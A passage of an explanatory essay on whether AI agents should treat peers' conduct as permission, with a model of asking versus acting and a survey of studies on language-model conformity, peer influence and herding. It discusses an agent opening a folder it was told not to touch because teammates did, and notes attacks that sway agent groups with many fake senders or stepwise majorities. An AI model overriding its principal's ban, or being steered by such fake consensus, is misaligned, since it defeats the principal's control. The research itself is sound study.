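The strength of this evidence depends heavily on what the principal has seen. Suppose agents have opened the folder five times and the principal has never objected. Suppose also that a principal who still wanted it shut would object half the times they noticed, while one who had changed their mind would never object. If the principal noticed all five times, the silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5^5, or 32, in favour of a change of mind. If the principal notices only one time in ten, the chance of an objection each time falls to 5%, and the ratio is 1/0.95^5, or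 about 1.3. The second figure is probably more realistic because agents work fast and people read few of their logs, so a widespread practice among agents may show only that nobody has been looking.

Permission for one occasion is also weak evidence of permission for the next. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI doesn't want its models to treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. If a log shows that a teammate opened the folder with the principal's approval on Monday, an agent can't tell from it whether the approval extended to Tuesday, let alone to other agents.

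### Rules that have outlived their reason

Principals sometimes forget to withdraw rules they no longer need. Perhaps the ban on the folder dates from a week when auditors were editing the files, and the auditors have since left. The first sign that the ban is outdated may be that teammates open the folder without trouble. An agent that could never respond to such signs would keep following rules its principal had forgotten to withdraw.

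The published texts leave some room for this objection. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI says an instruction does not apply if a later one at the same level supersedes it or if the model suspects it is a mistake. A generous reading of "mistake" would include a rule that nobody remembered to cancel. The 2026 revision suggests a narrower reading. In it, OpenAI encourages a model to consider how a user might respond to new information and to raise the matter, but warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model's guess about what a user would choose does not count as the user's choice.

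The narrower reading is safer for bans, because an agent seldom knows all the reasons for one. The auditors may have left, but a privacy rule that the principal never mentioned may still apply. A report about peers can deserve a different response when it favours more caution. If an agent hears that all its teammates have stopped using a tool that it may still use, it can stop and ask, which does little harm even if the report is false. Wrongly acting on a report that a ban has been lifted may do irreversible harm. An attacker could still exploit this caution to slow a team down, so an agent shouldn't stop indefinitely because of an anonymous message.

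### Asking, and what it costs

The usual reply to these objections is that the agent should tell the principal what it has learned and ask. To see when this is worthwhile, let P be the probability that the principal would allow the action, G the gain if it is allowed, L the loss if it is not, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. If the principal answers correctly, the expected values are

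acting without asking: P × G − (1 − P) × L

asking first: P × G − c

Asking is therefore better than acting whenever c is less than (1 − P) × L, and better than giving up whenever c is less than P × G. With P = 0.9, G = 10, L = 50 and c = 1, acting is worth 4 on average, asking is worth 8 and giving up is worth 0. In this example, an agent that is 90% sure of permission should still ask unless c is more than 5.

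Cornelißen describes an example in the revised Spec that follows this pattern. An agent pays a user's bills automatically, but if the bank details on a bill have changed, it checks with the user first, because asking takes little time and a payment to a fraudster might be impossible to recover.

Asking takes a lot of people's time when many agents do it. If 300 agents each ask one person the same question and each answer takes five minutes, that person spends 25 hours answering. People who face a stream of such requests may also start approving them without reading, so their answers no longer serve as a check. One remedy is to ask once on behalf of the whole team and have the principal, who has the authority to decide, record the answer where every agent can read it but none can edit it.

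When the agent can't reach anyone before the deadline, it has to choose between acting and holding back. With the same numbers, holding back gives up an expected gain of 4, which is a real drawback of the stricter version of the view. The argument for holding back anyway is that the agent's estimate of P may be wrong. If the true probability is 80% rather than 90%, acting loses 2 on average. An agent trained with rewards for finishing tasks may well overestimate P, and copies of it would all make the same error. But when L is small and the action is easy to reverse, even a fairly large error in P does little harm, and refusing to act is harder to defend.

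An agent can often do something useful in between. OpenAI advises its models to favour reversible steps, keep actions in proportion to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises, and to balance these against getting the work done. The agent with the financial summary could finish every part that doesn't need the folder, mark the missing figures, and leave a note saying that its teammates have apparently found them in the folder.

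A principal can also settle the matter in advance, by naming a deputy or by telling the agent what to do if no answer comes by a certain time. Without such an instruction, the view is hardest to defend when waiting does serious harm. If a fault is deleting customers' records overnight and the agent can stop it only by opening a folder it has been told not to touch, obeying an absolute ban could harm the principal far more than breaking it would. Even then, the teammates' conduct gives the agent no permission. If the agent should open the folder, the reason is the emergency, which would be just as good a reason if no other agent had opened it.

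## Do language models give too much weight to peers' answers?

In many versions of Asch's line experiment, language models have abandoned right answers after reading that others chose a wrong one. That alone doesn't show that they give their peers' answers too much weight, because an agent that defers exactly when it should will still sometimes follow peers who are wrong. Researchers can test for excessive deference in two ways. They can tell the model how accurate its peers are and compare its shift with the one Bayes' rule requires. They can also change something irrelevant to accuracy, such as the colour of the peers' team, and see whether the model's answers change.

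### Unanimous wrong answers

Early experiments don't settle whether models give too much weight to peers' answers. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed models a question and several other participants' answers. The more participants gave the same wrong answer, the more often the models adopted it, on both factual and subjective questions. When the participants disagreed, adding more of them hardly affected Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the one model tested this way. This is compatible with sensible updating, since under Bayes' rule opposing reports cancel. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) measured both conformity and independence, and studied how each changed with the length of the interaction and the size of the majority. A larger majority is also stronger evidence, so a model that follows it more often may be reasoning well.

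In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) showed twelve open-weight models a reference line, colour or group of dots and asked which of two options matched it. They kept only images for which a model answering alone chose the right option with a probability of 1, so the models apparently needed no help. The prompt then listed up to ten other participants who had all chosen the wrong option. Every model became more likely to answer wrongly, and some gave the wrong answer almost every time. For Qwen2.5 32B, the model they studied most closely, the effect was much weaker when a fifth of the listed answers were correct, and it almost vanished when half were.

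Even an agent that is right 99.9% of the time should defer to four independent opponents who are each right 90% of the time. The prompt didn't include the participants' accuracy, so a model that assumed they were good at such an easy task had some reason to defer. The experiment therefore shows that models strongly tend to follow the group, but not how much of that tendency is excessive.

Another of its results is harder to explain as sensible updating. Models conformed more on harder images, as they should if their own evidence was weaker. They should also have conformed less when they were more confident. But Bellina and colleagues measured confidence by the score a model gave the right option, and found that it had no consistent effect once they accounted for difficulty.

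Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six much newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill the blank in ten sentences, a hundred times per sentence. They then asked it to choose between its favourite word, an alternative and two fillers, first without and then with a list of 1, 2, 5 or 10 participants who had all chosen the alternative. When the alternative was a word the model had sometimes used to fill the blank, the model chose it 49 percentage points more often with ten participants listed than with none. When the model had never used the word, the increase was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to its favourite, 24 if it was less close and zero if its meaning was very different. For words the models had used, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted least,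 by 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most, by 73.

A Bayesian reader would also move much further towards a plausible answer than towards an implausible one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a probability of 30% to 81%, but a probability of 0.1% to only 1%. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten changed the average shift by less than three points. Ten independent witnesses should count for more than five, but a reader who suspected that the participants had copied one another would shift about as far for ten as for five. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou didn't test whether the models reason this way. More than one word can fit a blank, so a shift towards the group need not be a mistake. The two researchers do warn that an attacker could try to exploit the pattern by leading a model to a far-fetched answer in small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents.

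### Comparisons with Bayes' rule

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, made the most direct comparison. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then told each model that another language model, right on a stated percentage of such questions, had given the same answer, the opposite answer or no visible answer. The adviser was fictional, so the experimenters could set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. They measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right.

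With one adviser and two options, an agent should switch to the adviser's answer if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the agent's confidence in its own answer. The table compares this rule with the behaviour of Gemma 3 12B when the adviser disagreed and the model couldn't see its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Model should switch if its confidence is below | Model usually switched if its confidence was below | Likelihood ratio the advice deserved | Likelihood ratio the switching implies |
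|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 1 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 60% | 92% | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 70% | 96% | 2.3 | 24 |

Gemma treated an adviser that was right half the time on a two-option question, which is no better than guessing, as if it were right 77% of the time. Across all levels of accuracy, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule requires when the adviser disagreed and 1.1 times as far when the adviser agreed. The prompt also said that the adviser had been trained on the same dataset. This makes shared mistakes more likely, so Gemma had reason to move less than the Bayesian figure, and the true excess may be larger.

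The same experiment also revealed a bias in the opposite direction. When Gemma could see its own first answer and received no advice, its confidence in that answer was too high by 0.21 on average. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched answers 39% of the time if it could see its first answer and 85% of the time if it couldn't. Its final confidence in its first answer was too low by 0.30 when that answer was hidden, but too high by only 0.09 when it was visible, because the two biases nearly cancelled. Whether a model defers too much can therefore depend on a detail such as whether its earlier answer is still in the prompt.

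GPT-4o had both biases as well, while a small DeepSeek model ignored the advice. These models are now old, but Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a related fault in more recent ones. They measured how probable a model considered each possible answer before and after it read a message proposing one of them. They described the change with the equation

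final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the message

Under Bayes' rule, the weight w on an agent's prior belief is 1, since a message adds to the agent's earlier evidence without erasing it. In nine open-weight models doing multi-step arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in one of two answers, and w is 0.4. Its odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 2.4 to 1, which is equivalent to 71% confidence. Two disagreeing teammates who are each right 70% of the time could then make it switch its answer, although under Bayes' rule it would take three.

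The messages in this study came from a user or a tool, and none was labeled as a peer's. Every model gave less weight to messages from tools (0.00 to 0.44) than to messages from users (0.30 to 0.85). Since peers' messages often reach an agent as tool outputs, the figures for tools may be more relevant.

Kawada and Kellis gave models logic problems in which a valid answer must satisfy every rule on a list. When asked only to check a proposed answer that broke a rule, the models could often reject it. But when they were asked to solve the problem and received the same answer in a message, they adopted 93 to 100% of the answers they had rejected. This is the study's clearest sign of excessive deference, because an answer that breaks a rule is wrong however reliable its source is.

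Models were also most easily misled by their own typical mistakes. When a message proposed a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, Gemma 4 31B accepted it 65% of the time if it was the model's own most common wrong answer, and 6% of the time if it was another comparable wrong answer. Some of that difference is reasonable, because an answer that already seemed likely needs less support. But a teammate running on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so an agent is most likely to accept the errors that its copies are most likely to report.

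A wrong message sometimes helped. On problems that a model almost never solved alone, a wrong answer close to the right one raised its success rate from 0.4% to 16%. On problems that it solved alone 76% of the time, the same kind of message cut its success rate to 22%. No single level of trust suits both cases, even if the source is equally accurate in each.

### Which models give way

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) paired seven open-weight models on three tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, answering yes-or-no questions that need common sense, and detecting sarcasm. When two models disagreed, one read the other's label and explanation next to its own and decided again. The researchers scored the shift from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete reversal), and most scores were above 0.5. Neither a model's confidence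 nor its size, compared with its peer's, reliably predicted whether it would keep its answer.

The models that repeated their own labels most consistently tended to be the easiest to persuade. Gemma 27B was highly consistent on the sarcasm task but still had an influence score of 0.89 there. It had good reason to defer to almost any competent peer, because its consistent labels were often wrong. Only about half the texts deserved each label, but Gemma gave 92% of them the same one on every attempt, so it can't have been right about more than roughly 62%.

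Laustsen and colleagues compared the models' performance before and after the exchange, but didn't calculate what Bayes' rule would require. Performance improved most on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally fell on the easier task of judging sentiment. This suggests that models deferred too often on tasks where their own judgment was good. Persuasion depended more on the model receiving the message than on the one sending it. Small Gemma and Llama models persuaded larger models from the same family at least as well as the larger ones persuaded them, but small Qwen models had little effect on large ones.

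Models moved away from a peer's answer in about 7% of exchanges on sentiment and 15% on sarcasm. An agent should never become surer of its answer because a peer that is usually right disagrees, but a poor explanation can be evidence against the conclusion it supports. In one variation, the experimenters swapped the labels and explanations of Llama 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, so that each read its own reasoning as if it were the peer's. Both models still gave more weight to GPT-OSS's reasoning, so they were responding at least partly to the content of the explanations.

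Models can also make too little use of what peers know. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and could learn from their peers' choices. Tests with simple programs that use no language model confirmed that this information was useful. For the same amount of generated text, agents built on Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B gained no clear advantage from their peers, and agents built on GPT-OSS-20B did worse with peers than alone.

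Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hypothetical investment decisions. The models followed the crowd somewhat less often than the 65 to 75% the paper cites for people in cascade experiments. This isn't obviously an improvement, because people in such experiments already follow others slightly less than they should. When the prompt described the model as an investor who valued collective wisdom, the rate rose to 90%. A figure for how much language models defer is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

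### Who is watching and who is speaking

Bellina and colleagues told models either that the other participants would see their answer or that they wouldn't, and otherwise kept the task the same. Most models conformed more when told that the others would see their answer. No estimate of the participants' accuracy can justify this difference, because whether others will see an answer has no bearing on whether it is right. The difference corresponds to what Deutsch and Gerard called normative influence.

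Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, separated the two kinds of influence more fully. They asked six models to vote on whether a room should display an apple or a banana. They gave each model a preference and told it that several colleagues preferred the other fruit. When four colleagues disagreed, four of the six models switched more often in a named ballot than in an anonymous one. GPT-5.1 barely responded to the named ballot but switched much more often when it was also told that the vote would affect its performance evaluation. To test informational influence, they told the models that the colleagues had seen the room's walls and lighting, and five of the six then switched more often. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, responded to neither kind of influence.

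The fruit experiment has no wrong answer, so a voter who goes along with colleagues to keep the peace hasn't made a factual error. It shows that models respond to social pressure as well as to information. Bellina and colleagues' image experiment shows that an audience can also make models' answers to factual questions worse.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) also tested the effect of labeling the peers. They gave twelve open-weight models nine tasks, including science questions and logic puzzles, along with fabricated responses from seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows how often they switched when the prompt assigned both the model and its peers to groups.

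| Groups | Peers in the model's own group | Peers in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistant or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The increase for peers of the model's own family and the decrease for human peers could be due to chance, but the other changes from 13.3% are statistically significant. Models followed peers from their own group, blue or green, four times as often as peers from the other, even though the groups had no meaning. The response to model families is arguably backwards, because models from the same company share more of their mistakes. If anything, a model should learn more from seven agreeing models of another family than from seven of its own.

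Bellina and colleagues found that models followed participants labelled "chatbots" less than unlabelled ones, and those labelled "scientists" or "judges" more. The effect of a label may also depend on how the prompt describes the model itself. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models described as AI assistants followed other AI assistants more than people. Deferring to real scientists can be sensible, but anyone who can write a message can also label its sender a scientist. Kawada and Kellis found the same weakness with claims about where an answer came from. All nine models were more likely to accept a wrong number from a user who said a calculator had shown it than from one who only said they believed it, by a median of 18 percentage points.

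Soffer and colleagues then added one peer that gave the right answer. A dissenter from the majority's own group made little difference, which isn't surprising, because under Bayes' rule one dissenter among equally reliable peers cancels only one of seven votes. But when the majority belonged to the model's group and the dissenter didn't, the models adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7% with no dissenter. That increase would make sense only if members of the other group were usually wrong.

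### Resisting wrong peers without losing right ones

A good safeguard would stop a model from giving up right answers but still let peers correct its wrong ones. Hu (2026) explains in *One Axis, No Brake* why that is difficult. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that relies on the model's own signals works only as well as those signals indicate whether that answer was right.

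Hu scored signals by how reliably they rank right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six families of open-weight models, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter based on confidence could catch about 95% of harmful revisions only by also blocking most of the beneficial ones. Hu also adjusted the models' internal activity along a direction associated with being correct, which changed how often they revised, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. Hu counts every move away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even though the new answer may also be wrong when a question has several options, so the real benefits of revising are probably smaller than these figures imply.

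The value of such a filter depends on the peers. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time on two-option questions and hears from one independent peer, and a filter blocks 95% of the agent's changes from a right answer to a wrong one and 60% of its changes from wrong to right.

| Peer's accuracy | Agent never revises | Agent always follows the peer | Agent follows the peer through the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
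| 80% | 70% right | 80% right | 78.9% right |
| 60% | 70% right | 60% right | 75.8% right |

With the better peer, the agent scores about one percentage point lower using the filter than following the peer every time, because the filter blocks more than half of the useful corrections. With the worse peer, it scores almost 16 points higher. An imperfect filter can therefore be worth using when an agent doesn't know how reliable its peers are. A test that includes only peers who give wrong answers would not show the loss.

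*CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) filters the conversations instead of the revisions. On a set of mathematics problems, agents that had seen two peers' answers changed from right to wrong over 15% more often than from wrong to right. This difference may partly reflect the agents' starting accuracy, since agents that are mostly right to begin with have more right answers to lose. In the *CONCAT* system, every agent answers before it sees any other answer. Agents that agree form a group, only the most confident member of each group takes part in the discussion, and the system drops exchanges that it predicts will be unhelpful. With Qwen2.5-14B, this halved the response time compared with a full debate and gave an average accuracy of 86%, but the average doesn't show how many useful corrections the dropped exchanges would have brought.

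Keeping the agent's own answer visible to it is a simpler measure. Kumaran and colleagues found that this more than halved how often Gemma 3 12B switched answers when an adviser disagreed. It doesn't work on every model. In the experiment by Laustsen and colleagues, removing Qwen 72B's earlier answer from the prompt raised Llama 70B's influence over it from 0.13 to 0.76, but removing Llama's answer left Qwen's influence over Llama at 0.53. Seeing its earlier answer also makes a model more likely to keep a wrong one. But even when Gemma could see its answer, it switched more often for more accurate advisers, so it still took the quality of the advice into account.

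In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, asking models to reason step by step before answering cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. The majority was always wrong, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning would also make models reject good corrections. Hu found that models trained to reason at length were no better at telling whether their own answers were right.

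Some changes to what an agent sees should do little harm. Removing arbitrary group labels takes away no information about the answer, though removing a verified record of a peer's expertise would. Including the peers' reasons can help. When Laustsen and colleagues removed the explanations and left only the labels, Llama 70B's influence over Qwen 72B rose from 0.13 to 0.53, although Qwen's influence over Llama fell slightly. Reporting real disagreement also matters, since Hu found that a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one.

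Hu recommends giving the model new evidence before it revises, such as a retrieved document or the result of an outside check. In the logic problems, models adopted invalid answers even when they could recognise them as invalid, which suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on the model to act on a check's result. Where a conclusive test exists, the developer can run it as a separate step and discard any proposed answer that fails, without losing correct updates, since a right answer always passes.

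## Do groups of AI agents correct a shared mistake?

The evidence so far suggests that groups of AI agents don't reliably correct a shared mistake. In most experiments where language models see and build on one another's choices, the choice that leads early tends to keep or extend its lead. Whether the group recovers depends largely on how strongly the agents would favor a different choice on their own. Few of these experiments have a right answer, so a "mistake" usually means a choice that the agents would not have made separately.

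Most of the conformity experiments described earlier can't show whether groups correct a shared mistake, because the experimenters supplied the peers' answers. For a mistake to keep spreading through a group, each agent's choice has to become evidence for the agents that choose next. Suppose each agent would pick the wrong spreadsheet 30% of the time on its own, and 60% of the group have already picked it. If agents that see this majority pick the wrong spreadsheet 55% of the time, they are conforming, but the majority shrinks as they choose again. If they pick it 70% of the time, the majority grows.

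Experiments that tell agents what the majority chose may also exaggerate conformity. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines an experiment in which each agent read a count of how many others had chosen each option. When the researchers replaced that count with a round-table discussion, herd behaviour fell significantly, and in some configurations disappeared. The researchers argue that leading models recognise the classic experiment and respond to its apparent purpose.

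### Popular songs

The largest test of feedback copies a well-known experiment on people. In Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, participants listened to a few songs from an online market of 48 unfamiliar ones and could download those they liked. Some participants saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest were split into eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Downloads were spread less evenly across songs in these worlds than among people choosing alone, and different songs did well in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site ranked songs by downloads.

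Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted this design for 168,480 agents built on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and gave the agents titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. The agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

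For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received so far in their own world, with the titles in random order. Hashemi and colleagues call this weak influence. In eight more worlds, under strong influence, agents saw these counts with the titles sorted by popularity.

Their first measure, divergence, compares a song's share p of all recommendations in one of these worlds with its share q among the independent agents. It is the sum, over all songs, of

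p × log(p/q)

Divergence is zero when the songs' shares are the same as they would be with independent agents. If two songs would each get half of independent agents' recommendations, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37. The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds of the same kind. If agents always exaggerate the popularity of the same favourites, divergence is high and unpredictability is low. If luck decides which songs become popular, both are high.

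Every model diverged significantly from its independent choices under both weak and strong influence. On average, models diverged about nine times as far as people did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Models that don't reason at length before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence, and they were nearly twice as unpredictable. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

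More capable models diverged less. The rank correlation between divergence and a general capability index was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation was just short of statistical significance. Most of the high scorers were reasoning models, and a sample of 13 models is too small to separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. All 13 are older than GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which should herd less on this task if the trend continues.

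Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether the recommendations of the first 30 agents in a world predicted those of later agents. The table compares how well they did so with how closely songs' shares in the influence worlds matched their shares among independent agents. Both measures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Weak influence: match with independent choices | Weak influence: match with first 30 | Strong influence: match with independent choices | Strong influence: match with first 30 |
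|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Later agents can closely match the first 30 without copying them. Models choosing independently concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did, so 30 agents are a better sample of a model's taste than 30 people are of human taste. A more informative test compares how well the first 30 agents and the model's independent preferences each predict later choices in the same population. For GPT-5, the two predict similarly well, so its later agents may largely have shared the first agents' preferences. In the Gemma 3 4B worlds under strong influence, the first 30 agents predicted later choices almost perfectly, while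 the model's independent preferences predicted very little.

To test for self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, and measured how closely each half matched the independent ranking. Among people, the later half matched better in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was about zero.

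That average includes both GPT-5, which had little to correct because it stayed fairly close to its independent ranking throughout, and Gemma 3 4B, which had drifted far from its own. Hashemi and colleagues also note that a longer run might still have produced a correction.

The comparison with people is only qualitative, because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also strongly favoured songs near the top of a list, whatever their popularity, so some of the human herding under strong influence was a response to position.

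A more basic limit is that a ranking of songs has no right answer, so returning to the independent ranking counts as correction here. On a factual question, copies of one model that answer separately tend to make the same errors, so a group could return to its independent answer and still be wrong.

### Agreement on arbitrary options

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied how agents influence each other when they have only the others' choices to guide them. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it every other agent's current option and asked it to choose again, until each had chosen about ten times. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous in every run, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did.

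Let m be the share of agents holding option A minus the share holding option B. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Any majority tends to dissolve if β is below 1, while a small majority tends to grow if β is above 1. With β = 2, for example, an agent that sees a 52% majority joins it 54% of the time.

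Full agreement is harder to reach in larger groups. With β = 2, an agent that faces a unanimous group chooses the other option 1.8% of the time, which means about one dissenter in a group of 50 and about 18 in a group of 1,000. The researchers estimate that full agreement among N agents requires a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of N, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew. The largest group likely to agree was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested.

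Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, notes that the experiment had no correct answer, memory, reward or differences in information between agents. The agents therefore lost nothing by following the majority. The results show that a large group can settle on one option without being told to, which is useful for choices such as a date format. They don't show how the same models would respond to a majority that contradicted their own evidence.

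### Groups that stay with the option they like less

A follow-up study gave the agents a reason to resist. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran the experiment on nine models with 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. Models lean towards one side of many of these pairs. The researchers added this leaning, h, to the formula:

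P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent that sees an evenly split group chooses A, the option it prefers, 60% of the time. But if more than about 60% of the group starts on B, the group tends to move further towards B and settle with about 96% of agents there. If agents prefer A strongly enough to choose it more than about 74% of the time from an even split, B can no longer hold a lasting majority, and the group returns to A from any starting point.

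Real groups behaved much like this. Fifty Gemma 3 27B agents always returned to favoring renewable energy, no matter how many started out favoring fossil fuels. On a question about how to classify gender, groups that started evenly split consistently moved to one position, but when 90% of agents started with the other position, virtually every group stayed with it. According to the formula, groups could get stuck this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Simulations that started with 95% of agents on the less preferred side broadly confirmed where the boundary lies.

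De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents tipped a group of 50, and the group kept its new position after they were removed. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In some cases, a number of stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group would be enough.

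The formula also indicates how hard it is to reverse such a change. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, it takes about 15 stubborn agents to push a group of 50 from its preferred option to the other one, and six to push it back. Correcting the group is easier because the agents' own leaning helps, but it still requires some stubborn agents.

An attacker may not even need many agents, because one sender posting under many names would have the same effect.

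These results are weaker evidence about safety than some descriptions of them suggest. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that conformity could lead models to adopt "unsafe values". In the experiment, a group counted as "misaligned" simply if it held the opposite position to the one it would reach from an even start. Most of the opinion pairs concerned contested political questions, and a few were matters of taste, such as tea or coffee. No agent did anything harmful. The agents also couldn't see their own previous opinions, which may have made them easier to sway.

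The two research groups also disagree about capable models. Hashemi and colleagues found that these models herded less, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found that larger and more capable models generally followed majorities more. The tasks may explain much of the difference. A better model may make more use of the lyrics when choosing songs, but when choosing between two bare labels it can do little except read the list of opinions, which it may do more accurately. De Marzo and colleagues also turned off or minimised reasoning in the models that offered it, while the reasoning models in the song experiment could use it.

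### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents can also settle on a shared practice when each sees only one other agent at a time. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent named one of ten letters, winning 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five encounters, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. With each of the four models tested, the group still converged on a single letter, and with three of them it did so by the time each agent had played about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also converged.

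Groups favoured some letters even when individual agents did not. With only two letters to choose from, Q and M, agents built on Llama 3.1 70B began with no measurable preference. After one encounter, they nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. By the third encounter, their response to a mixed history depended on which letter had come first, and this slightly favoured M. As this effect repeated across the group, M usually became the convention. A developer who tested the agents only before their first encounter would have missed this bias.

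The researchers then let a group agree on one letter and introduced agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to change the convention depended heavily on the model and the letter. One Llama 3 70B group switched with 2%, or about one agent in 48, while a Llama 2 70B group needed 67%. The researchers cite an experiment on people that put the threshold at 25%. Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned the letter the model favoured less even when no such agents were introduced. So a unanimous group can switch conventions without outside pressure, but here it moved towards whichever letter the model favoured.

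Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had models play the game with pairs of words in groups of different sizes. They measured how likely models were to give each response for each possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. In small groups, a few early matches could settle the outcome, so it varied between runs. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

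Groups sometimes settled on the word that individual agents liked less. For one pair of words, this tended to happen in groups of six or more Llama agents. Running a small group again may reveal a mistake that arose by chance, but a large group may reach the same wrong answer every time, and that consistency could easily be mistaken for confirmation.

### Who sees whom

Agents on a real network see different numbers of peers. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents built on a small model, Mistral 7B. Each agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it. On two kinds of network, a post spread to at least half the agents if enough of them had shared it at the start. That threshold ranged from 6% to 21% of agents, depending on the post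 and the network.

The agents responded to the number of sharers as well as the proportion. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. If the other contacts had all seen the post and rejected it, 80 refusals and 20 shares should discourage an agent more than 8 refusals and 2 shares. An agent that counts only the sharers would become easier to mislead as it follows more accounts. The experiment can't show whether agents would correct a shared mistake, because they could not take back a post once they had shared it.

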